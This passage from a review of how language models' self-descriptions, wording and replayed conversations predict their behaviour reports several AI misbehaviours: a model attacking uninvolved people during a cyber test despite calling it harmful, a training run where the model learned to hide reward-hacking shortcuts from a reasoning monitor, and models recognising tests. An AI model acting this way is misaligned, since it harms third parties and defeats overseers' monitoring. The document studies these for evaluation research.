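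To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each trait, and had every model answer each one five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Then 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five traits, with a median of 37 ratings per model. The table shows how well the models' self-descriptions matched those ratings.

| Trait | A high scorer's self-description | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval | Corrected for unreliability |
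|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers | .18 | −.21 to .46 | .26 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | −.54 to .23 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.49 to .16 | −.18 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | −.33 to .47 | .14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | .40 | −.18 to .70 | .71 |
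| Average | | .09 | −.07 to .18 | |

With a correlation of .09, people would give the higher rating to the model with the higher self-rating about 53 percent of the time.

Unreliable ratings only partly explain the low correlations between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them. The ratings had reliabilities of .31 to .62, so even a perfect self-description could have correlated only about .55 to .78 with them, and most of the observed correlations are far lower. The mismatch on guardedness is especially informative because people rated that trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about 2 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

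Verbosity is a partial exception, because people tended to see models as prone to disclaimers and introductions when the models described themselves that way. But with 25 models, a correlation has to be about .40 to be statistically significant, so this one is borderline, and its confidence interval runs from slightly negative to strongly positive.

The other single-trait intervals are nearly as wide. The true correlation for responsiveness could be negative, or it could be as high as .46, which would be better than the usual agreement between a friend's rating and a person's own. The average across the five traits is much more precise, and its upper limit of .18 rules out self-descriptions that are moderately good on average, though not for any particular trait.

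One weakness of the ratings is that people rated every reply on all five traits, even though some requests, such as one for a dinner recipe, give a model little opportunity to be guarded. When Contreras used only the four requests aimed at each trait, the average correlation between self-descriptions and ratings was .01, though this left few ratings per model. The self-descriptions also mostly failed to match simple counts of features in the text and, for every trait except responsiveness, ratings by other language models.

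The models' self-descriptions also depended on the form of the question. Contreras wrote both statements and situations for each of the original topics. A model that scored high on the statements should also have scored high on the situations, but the two rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

Contreras suggests that training produces a coherent "helpful assistant" self-description without making the model's behaviour match it. Models may be especially inaccurate about their caution because developers care a lot about it, so training influences what models say about caution more than what they say about disclaimers. This hypothesis is plausible, but the study didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

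### Asking about one specific behaviour

Another possible reason for the poor predictions is that the questions are too broad. People's stated intentions predict their behaviour better than their personality traits do. According to Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, a question predicts behaviour best if it specifies the action and the situation. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about .47 with behaviour.

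In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 11 models and four tasks: risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. A Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious in general, while the new items for the card game asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. The new items covered opposite approaches to each task, such as avoiding losses in some runs and seeking gains in others.

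The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and question versions and correlated its answers with its behaviour across those runs. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged .40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range found in people.

Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour under the same favourable conditions. In each of the three tasks, the most predictive trait correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07. Of 88 correlations between traits and task behaviour in individual models, 3 were significant, and 2 of those were in the wrong direction. About 4 significant correlations would be expected by chance.

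The correlation averaged .40 but varied widely between models. Across all four tasks, it was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers suggested. A method that works on one model may not work on another, even one from the same developer.

### What survives in a new conversation

A match between a model's self-description and its behaviour within one conversation may not reveal a disposition. The questions are still in the prompt when the task begins, and a language model generates its next words from everything in the prompt. Questions about playing carefully can therefore act as a mild instruction to play carefully. A new conversation will start without those questions, so the model may behave differently.

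Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the correlation for the set of questions that best predicted behaviour on each task. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour with the questionnaire in the conversation matched its behaviour without it.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
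|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models' answers were still fairly consistent, correlating .59 between the two arrangements. But how readily a model gave in to a user when the questionnaire was in the conversation was unrelated to how readily it gave in otherwise, because the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

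Models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour best on honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a model's stated attitude to expressing confidence and the way it revises its confidence come from the same training, so neither depends much on what else is in the prompt. They call this conclusion provisional because the honesty questions didn't let them rule out a general response style, such as a tendency to give high numbers, which could affect both the answers and the confidence ratings.

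The implicit-bias result also held, but in the opposite direction, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected a mismatch, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can also show this pattern. There may be a simpler explanation. If each run's behaviour was scored as a match or mismatch with the approach described in the questions, a model that always endorsed fairness and always gave stereotyped answers would produce a negative correlation even if neither influenced the other. Under either explanation, an evaluator who expected the model to act on its stated intention would be wrong.

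Across the four tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations between self-description and behaviour in separate conversations, at .65 and .66. The large Qwen model that had stood out in Han's study fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent across conversations, but if a model's behaviour hadn't matched its self-description without a persona, it didn't match with one either. Personas lowered the correlation for honesty from .53 to .38.

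All seven people who wrote Han's study also co-wrote this one, and the tasks are largely the same, so the second failure of the Big Five doesn't independently confirm the first. Contreras's independent study reached a similar result with different questions and measures of behaviour. It didn't test specific intentions, so the finding that these predict behaviour better comes from a single research group.

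Even the .53 for honesty comes from comparing runs of the same model, so it doesn't show that a chatbot with a better attitude to honesty is more honest than a rival. To show that, researchers would have to ask many models the same specific questions and compare the models' average behaviour in separate conversations.

### How a question changes the model's state

Questions can also change what happens inside a model. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small models hold conversations and rate states such as happiness or interest from 0 to 9. The researchers compared these ratings with probes, which are measures computed from a model's internal activity. The happiness probe, for instance, measured how closely that activity resembled the activity produced when the model wrote cheerfully instead of sadly.

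The ratings corresponded mostly to the model's state after it had received the question. Among the models and states with a clear positive link, the probe explained 2.0 percent of the variance in ratings when the researchers took the measurement before the question, and 13.6 percent when they took it afterwards. Asking the question shifted the state a great deal, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

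These were passing states in models much smaller than the leading chatbots, so the result provides little direct evidence about lasting dispositions. It is another reason to test behaviour in a conversation that contains no questionnaire. Self-reports may still have some value. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could.

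### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They varied how much evidence the model had that its target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the target.

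With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. It still kept attacking in every run until the researchers explicitly instructed it not to, which stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three of the models. The questions also asked the models to judge the action rather than predict whether they would take it, and people who call speeding dangerous may still speed. But an evaluator who expected the model to hold back because of its judgement would have been badly wrong, even though the question concerned a specific action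 in a specific situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to keep Mythos 5 within limits may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this without knowing more about how Anthropic had trained the model. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these simulations, but its written reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its behaviour. Its restraint may therefore be partly a response to signs of a test, and it could behave differently in tasks without them.

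## What the wording of a model's output reveals about its dispositions

An evaluator who distrusts a chatbot's self-description can analyse its ordinary writing instead, as a text profiler does with a colleague's email. Experiments that tell a model to play a character test how well it follows a description. They can make this method look very accurate, because the instruction changes the model's wording far more than personality changes people's. There is much less evidence about the model's own tendencies, and training can make a previously useful marker misleading.

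### How researchers score a model's text

The simplest method is to run LIWC on text the model has written. *Personality Vector* (2025), which tests a way of changing models' personalities, had each model write a 300-word self-introduction and scored each trait by averaging five LIWC categories, chosen from earlier research that included Yarkoni's study of bloggers. The categories for agreeableness were words about friends, social words, polite words, positive tone and negative emotion. Agreeable people use slightly fewer negative-emotion words, so that category's sign needs to be reversed before averaging. Otherwise, using more of those words would raise the agreeableness score. The scores for extraversion and neuroticism share two of their five categories, tentative words and words expressing certainty, which makes the two traits harder to tell apart.

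Some measures have even less support from research on people. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) treats a high share of commands as a sign of extraversion and impersonal wording as a sign of low agreeableness. It applied these measures to models' training texts, on the hypothesis that models pick up the style. But commands are common in technical documentation, so a chatbot explaining how to install a printer would score as more extraverted than one explaining the causes of a war.

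A second method replaces the questionnaire's rating scale with open questions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, adopted it because models' ratings depend on the order of the answer options. When they reversed the order, the two sets of answers agreed at only .40 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers rewrite the items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about language use, since items such as "can be moody" assume emotions.
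2. Psychologists check that the new questions still fit the traits.
3. The model answers in its own words.
4. A second model, the AI rater, turns each answer into a number.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have distinct traits that this procedure can measure. Open questions avoid the problem of option order, but the answers can still be self-descriptions, which can be flattering just as numerical self-ratings can. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), for example, the model writes a short sentence about itself in response to each of 44 statements, such as "has an assertive personality", and GPT-4 scores the sentences.

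The third method is to have people or an AI judge rate a conversation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used an AI judge, LIWC and a trained classifier on the same conversations. Only the judge took the rest of the dialogue into account. That context can matter a great deal, since "No." is a normal answer to a yes-or-no question but a rude one to a request for help.

### Models writing in character

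Researchers usually test whether such scores respond to personality by assigning the personality themselves. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be a character who was, for instance, "introverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic, and open to experience". They created ten personas for each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits, or 320 per model. Each persona filled in the Big Five Inventory and wrote a personal story of about 800 words.

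The questionnaire scores closely matched the assigned personas. GPT-4's extraverted and introverted personas differed by 5.5 standard deviations in extraversion, and the gaps for the other traits ranged from 4.2 to 6.3.

The researchers then ran LIWC-22 on the stories and looked for links between 81 word categories and the assigned traits. For comparison, they did the same with stream-of-consciousness essays by 2,467 people who had rated their own personalities. The table shows how many of the significant links in the essays also appeared in the stories.

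| Trait | Links in people's essays | Also in GPT-3.5's stories | Also in GPT-4's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |
| Total | 135 | 42 | 66 |

Jiang and colleagues describe a notable alignment with human word use, but GPT-4 reproduced only about half of the links between word use and personality found in people, and GPT-3.5 less than a third. Counting shared links also ignores how strong they are. A correlation of .04 is statistically significant with the 2,467 human essays, but it must reach about .11 with the 320 persona stories. A marker that is barely detectable in people and very strong in the personas would therefore count as a match.

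Some of the personas' word choices look like stereotypes. For example, conscientious personas used more words about achievement, but conscientious people did not use significantly more. Although the prompt prohibited it, 97 percent of GPT-3.5's stories and 32 percent of GPT-4's explicitly mentioned a trait. If a character says they are anxious, the count of anxiety words rises even if the style is otherwise unchanged.

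In *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), a simple classifier using only LIWC word counts distinguished "creative" personas from "analytical" ones with 98.5 percent accuracy. All of LIWC's categories together would place only about 57 percent of people on the correct side of the average for a trait. The comparison is uneven because the personas were opposites, while most people are near the middle. Even so, a profiler may be nearly useless on people despite its near-perfect accuracy on personas.

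Human readers could also recognise some of the assigned traits. Jiang and colleagues gave them 32 of GPT-4's stories that did not name a trait. When readers did not know that an AI had written the stories, their extraversion ratings correlated .64 with the personas' questionnaire scores, and the correlations for the other traits were .22 to .33. Among readers who knew, the correlation for extraversion was only .42. Both groups read the same stories, so beliefs about the author affected the ratings. An evaluator's raters will usually know that they are rating a chatbot.

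Language models imitate some personality traits better than others. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write with a trait set to a level from 1 to 5. An AI judge based on GPT-4o then listed the clues to the trait in each text and used them to assign a level. All four models could imitate openness, but nearly half of the texts meant to express some level of neuroticism contained no detectable sign of it. Most of the models tended to sound emotionally stable even when the prompt asked for high neuroticism.

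The judge may have caused part of this failure. Molchanova and colleagues found that, on a scale from −2 to 2, its scores differed from those of human annotators by an average of 1.77 points for neuroticism but only 0.44 for openness. They also found that 16 percent of the wording patterns in the generated texts came from the prompts, so some of the successful imitation was just repetition of the prompt.

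### Imitating a trait and having it

Recovering the assigned personality from a story shows only that the model followed its prompt, as with questionnaires that a model answers in character. The same model, GPT-4, wrote as both introverts and extraverts, so the stories cannot show which style is its own.

The same is true of the life stories Wigler and colleagues generated, although their matching tests with independent models suggest that the scores came from personality content in the stories, not from leaked biographical details.

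Companies often write a persona into a chatbot's instructions. If a shop tells its chatbot to be warm and patient, a personality profiler will probably give it a high agreeableness score. That score mostly reflects the shop's instruction and is weak evidence of whether the chatbot will work patiently through a complicated refund.

A model playing a character also adds details missing from the trait description. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent the person behind each set. The questionnaire includes a scale for psychoticism, roughly a tendency to be tough-minded and unconventional. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible psychoticism score, the share of GPT-4o's characters who were non-binary rose from 29 to 89 percent, and the share who were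 politically progressive from 35 to 98 percent. GPT-3.5's share of non-binary characters stayed below 1 percent. The characters therefore reflected each model's associations with a type of person, and some of those associations were stereotypes.

To find a disposition, researchers would have to study the model without an assigned character and check that its style stays similar across tasks and predicts what it does. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* describes a study in which models seemed to have different personalities when they wrote original posts and when they replied to others, while people's profiles stayed consistent. It concludes that researchers should treat a model's personality as behaviour that depends on its role. That is sensible, but the contrast with people is probably too sharp, because the students whom Mehl and colleagues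 recorded used emotion words quite differently in conversation and in essays.

A model's wording may reveal more about its dispositions when it fails to imitate a personality than when it succeeds. If a model sounds calm when prompted to sound anxious, the prompt can't explain the calm tone, which probably comes from training. The tone also persists under pressure to change, as a lasting tendency should. But this is a tendency in how the model writes, and Molchanova and colleagues did not test whether it also makes the model steadier in difficult tasks.

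### Counting features of ordinary replies

Contreras avoided personas by analysing the 25 models' replies to ordinary requests. People and AI judges rated the replies. Contreras also counted six features of the text and compared each model's average for each feature with its ratings on the trait that the feature was supposed to reflect.

| Feature of the replies | Trait | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with AI judges' ratings |
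|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Verbosity | .44 | .87 |
| Disclaimers ("please note") | Verbosity | .41 | .48 |
| Offers ("would you like") | Verbosity | .18 | .17 |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Responsiveness | .11 | .00 |
| Exclamation marks | Responsiveness | .06 | .05 |
| Refusal phrases ("I can't") | Guardedness | −.42 | .05 |

Only the first two features clearly correlated positively with people's ratings. Both are almost the same as the behaviour itself, since a model that adds disclaimers nobody asked for is verbose by definition. Even so, word count explains only 19 percent of the variance in the ratings. People rated whether a reply gave more information than the user had asked for, and a long answer to a complicated question may give only what was asked for.

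The refusal list was meant to measure guardedness, but models that used more of its phrases seemed less guarded to people (95 percent interval for the correlation, −.65 to −.12). The list includes "I'm unable", "consult a doctor" and "crisis line". A reply that fully answers a health question and then recommends a doctor can therefore add to the count, while a vague reply that avoids the question may contain none of the phrases. Contreras suggests that the list picked up polite deflections, because the requests were meant to bring out degrees of caution rather than outright refusals.

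Reply length may also have contributed. Contreras counted refusal phrases per reply rather than per hundred words, so models that write more have more chances to use one. If people see long replies as more engaged, longer replies would raise the phrase count and lower the guardedness rating.

The refusal count correlated .39 with how guarded the models said they were, although the interval just included zero. An evaluator who compared only these two measures would have found some apparent support for both, and could easily have missed that neither matched what people saw in the replies.

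### When AI judges agree with the model

AI judges did much better than the phrase list on guardedness. Their ratings correlated .63 with people's, probably because a judge can process the whole reply and the request it answers. The judges also agreed fairly well with people on verbosity (.53), but their ratings followed word count so closely that counting the words would have ranked the models nearly the same way.

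The results for responsiveness are harder to interpret. Raters judged whether a reply dealt with the user's specific situation or gave a generic answer. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, even though the AI judges and people agreed at .59. An evaluator who used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

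A shared preference for one style could produce this pattern. Suppose developers have trained most models towards a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. A model that has learned this style especially well will describe itself in those terms and write its replies that way, and an AI judge with similar training will rate those replies highly. People may care more about whether the reply fits the user's problem. The self-descriptions would then agree with the AI judges' ratings because of the shared style, without being accurate.

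Jiang and colleagues found a strong preference of this kind when GPT-4 rated stories that GPT-4 had written. Its average ratings for six qualities, such as readability and believability, ranged from 4.84 to 5.00 out of 5, while people's ranged from 3.70 to 4.32. Contreras used judge models from three developers and had none of them rate models from its own developer. That prevents direct favouritism but can't remove a preference that models from all three developers share.

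If there is such a style, it is subtler than length or formatting. When Contreras held reply length, formatting and exclamation marks constant, the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings rose from .53 to .67.

Contreras also tested a simpler explanation, that all three measures reflect a single quality, such as real responsiveness. Suppose that self-descriptions, people's ratings and judges' ratings correlate with that quality at *a*, *b* and *c*, all between 0 and 1, and have nothing else in common. The three correlations would then be:

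- *ab* between self-descriptions and people
- *ac* between self-descriptions and judges
- *bc* between people and judges

Multiplying the last two gives *abc*², which can't be larger than *ab*. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .32 with unrounded figures. The observed correlation is only .18, which suggests that the judges and the self-descriptions share something that people's ratings lack. Noise in people's ratings doesn't adequately explain the gap, because it would lower the .59 as well.

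But 25 models are too few to rule out that a single quality accounts for the results. The 95 percent interval for the difference between .18 and the minimum runs from −.36 to .07, which includes zero. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gives a p-value of .04, which would not remain significant after correcting for tests of all five traits. Several of the models also come from the same developers and probably resemble one another, so the sample provides less information than 25 unrelated models would.

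### How training can break a marker

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of shortcuts, or ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

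During the run, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. An evaluator who counted the words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent, so a monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have caught 89 percent of shortcuts at the start and 64 percent by the end.

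Suppose that an honest attempt earns 6 points on average, a shortcut earns 10, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses 5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 5 points, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 10. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so the model learns to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

The report also describes a comparable run after Google had stopped the penalty from affecting the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Both findings come from one comparison, and the run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different elsewhere.

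The same thing could happen to markers in ordinary replies. If developers penalise "I can't help with that", a model may learn to deflect in vaguer terms that aren't on a list of refusal phrases. If the people who rate replies during training prefer warm wording, a model may learn to use it everywhere, including in replies that don't address the user's problem. Warm wording would then reflect how developers trained the model rather than how well it treats users.

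A marker is safer to rely on when the wording is itself the behaviour. Penalising long replies should make them shorter, because a model can't lower its word count and still write as much. But a model can change how it talks about shortcuts or caution without changing what it does. Google gives the training run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An evaluator who relies on such a marker needs to know whether developers have trained the model on it, and must recheck it against the model's behaviour after each round of training.

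## Which limits carry over from people to language models

Someone evaluating a chatbot can collect as much text as the budget allows and can observe the model's behaviour directly, which a manager judging a colleague usually can't. But there are few independent models to compare it with, and a new version with the same name can behave differently. The table compares how each limit applies to language models and to people.

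| Limit | For language models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text | Weaker | A model can write any number of replies, but repeating a prompt adds no new situations |
| Other people's words in the text | No real counterpart | Logs show which words the model generated |
| Poor norm group | Worse | Few distinct models exist, and many are related |
| Unclear meaning of the trait | Worse | A human scale may measure something else in a model |
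| Lack of a good criterion | Weaker | Evaluators can observe and replay behaviour |
| Change in whoever is assessed | Worse | Versions, instructions and settings all affect behaviour |
| Awareness of being assessed | Carries over | Models can often tell tests from real use |
| Rare behaviour | Carries over | A clean test leaves room for many cases in heavy use |

### More text, but not always more situations

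In the Serbian essays, measuring a writer's use of anger words reliably would have taken 82 texts. A language model can produce that many in minutes, and the evaluator can easily leave out angry words that a user wrote.

How much the extra text helps depends on the prompts. Replies vary between prompts because the situations differ, and within a prompt because a model's output is partly random. If an evaluator uses *n* prompts and collects *k* replies to each, the variance of the average score is:

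(variance between prompts)/n + (variance within a prompt)/(nk)

Collecting more replies per prompt reduces only the second term. The table shows three ways of collecting 1,000 replies, assuming that 70 percent of a score's variance lies between prompts and 30 percent within them.

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Standard error, in standard deviations of a single reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
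| 20 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |

A thousand replies to one prompt show very precisely how the model handles that prompt, and almost nothing about how it handles others.

One reply to one prompt is even less informative. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between replies by the same model to the same prompt made up 11 to 34 percent of the total variance in creative tasks. But once there are many prompts, adding new ones reduces error more than repeating old ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that put new questions first.

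Rewording a prompt doesn't create a new situation either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about a disposition, used six paraphrases of each, and counted the results as 30 pieces of evidence, not 180. By the same reasoning, the 100 replies Contreras collected from each model cover only 20 situations.

### Too few models to compare

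A norm group for people can include thousands or even millions of writers. Contreras's 25 models are a large sample for this field, but a correlation of .20 in a sample that size has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.21 to .55. A researcher would need about 194 independent models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .20.

Counting language models by name overstates how many distinct ones there are. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of them are variants of a few base models. Researchers also haven't agreed on what population a sample of models should represent. An average over the whole leaderboard would mostly describe the base models people modify most, while an average over the most widely used chatbots would depend on a few products.

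Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of .74 to .82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

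These studies measured errors rather than dispositions, but they are a good reason not to treat 25 models as 25 independent cases. If Contreras's models counted as only 17 independent cases, one per developer, the interval around .20 would widen to a range of −.31 to .62.

Contreras checked for this problem by leaving out each developer's models in turn. No correlation of .20 or more between self-descriptions and ratings changed sign, but the group of questionnaire items that defined verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. A supposed trait of language models can therefore depend heavily on one company's products.

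### Whether a human scale measures the same thing

A model and a person can both score 4.2 on conscientiousness without having the same level of the same trait. Comparing their scores requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same trait level have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple model of one questionnaire item:

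X = α + λξ + ε

*X* is the answer, *ξ* the respondent's trait level and *ε* random error. The loading *λ* is how much the answer changes when the trait level rises by one unit, and the intercept *α* is the expected answer when the trait level is zero. The item "gets nervous easily" has a high loading on neuroticism in people. In language models, the loading could be close to zero if developers have trained them to deny having feelings, and the item would then measure that training instead of neuroticism.

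To test for invariance, researchers would give the same items to large samples of people and models. They would then use confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a structure chosen in advance, to check whether the loadings and intercepts differ between the groups by more than chance. Comparing average scores requires both to be equal across the groups. If models describe themselves more favourably than equally conscientious people do, their intercepts are higher, and some or all of GPT-5's lead over people on conscientiousness comes from that favourable self-description.

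Evidence suggests that questionnaires written for people often measure something other than the intended trait when given to models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being. A single component explained 47 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less with socially desirable statements. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in how readily they claim an inner life. This explanation is partial, since the content of the items accounted for just 22 percent of the differences in how strongly the items were related to the component.

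Items written for language models avoid some of these problems, but the traits they measure can still be misleading. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a dominant factor in models' ability test results seemed to be a proxy for model size. A factor labelled "boldness" could also be a proxy for size, so researchers should check whether it still predicts behaviour among models of similar size.

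Factor analysis works best with hundreds of respondents, and there are fewer clearly distinct models than that. Having one model play hundreds of personas would not solve this problem, because its answers would describe only the personas.

### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can rerun a conversation almost exactly to see how another language model would have handled it, which a manager can't do with an employee's client call. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the researchers compared the predicted rates with the actual ones.

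For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds that both methods measured.

The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a pointless web search, treating it as a calculator. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have arisen because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system, including its tools, closely enough.

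Evaluators outside the company can use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They typically predicted real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three, but their errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tool use or long tasks.

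A person or an AI still has to judge the replies, and the choice of judge can affect the ratings more than anything else. When Messing had three AI judges rate the safety of replies, differences between the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the estimated average rating, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent. A margin of error based only on repeated runs with one judge is therefore too narrow. AI judges are especially risky for factual questions. Kim and colleagues found that a judge using its own answers as the answer key tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct.

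### Which version, and with which settings

People's personalities usually change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Kaplan notes that providers update models under unchanged names, so last month's test results may describe a model that is no longer available to users.

The same model can also behave differently under different settings. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, then tested whether it would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require. When 75 percent of the answers were harmful, the model turned down these extras about as often as a version trained only on correct answers, as long as it could reason in writing first. With reasoning switched off, it turned them down 30 percentage points less often. Some companies switch reasoning off to save money, so a test with reasoning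 on could give them false confidence. Kaplan deliberately caused this change in a small model, and the gap may be smaller in the leading chatbots.

System prompts and personas also affect behaviour, so a test result applies only to the version of the model tested, with the instructions, tools and settings used in the test. For example, testing the bare model does not test a shop assistant that a company builds from it.

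### When the model can tell it is a test

People may behave better when they know someone is assessing them, and models may do the same. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76 to 89 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of the three main companies did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models also distinguished test prompts from real ones.

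Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change in the model as the others did. But this may not be true of every model, so it is safer to use material that doesn't look like a test. Replayed conversations are a good choice because Williams and colleagues found that models judged them to be tests about as rarely as they did real conversations.

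### What a clean test leaves possible

An evaluator who never sees a behaviour in testing can only put an upper limit on how common it is. If it occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to .05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(.05) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 2,500 replies contain no cases, the rate could still be as high as 3/2,500, or 0.12 percent. At that rate, a million conversations with one reply each would contain 1,200 cases.

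This calculation assumes that the judge catches every case and that the replies are independent. If the judge catches only 80 percent of cases, the limit rises to 0.15 percent. Using few prompts raises it far more. Suppose the 2,500 replies come from 20 prompts, and each situation either always or never triggers the behaviour. The evaluator has then checked only 20 situations, and up to 14 percent of all situations could still trigger it.

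Most flags can also be false alarms when a behaviour is rare. If it occurs in 0.1 percent of replies and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, about ten in every eleven flags are wrong. People therefore need to check flagged replies before anyone reports a rate.

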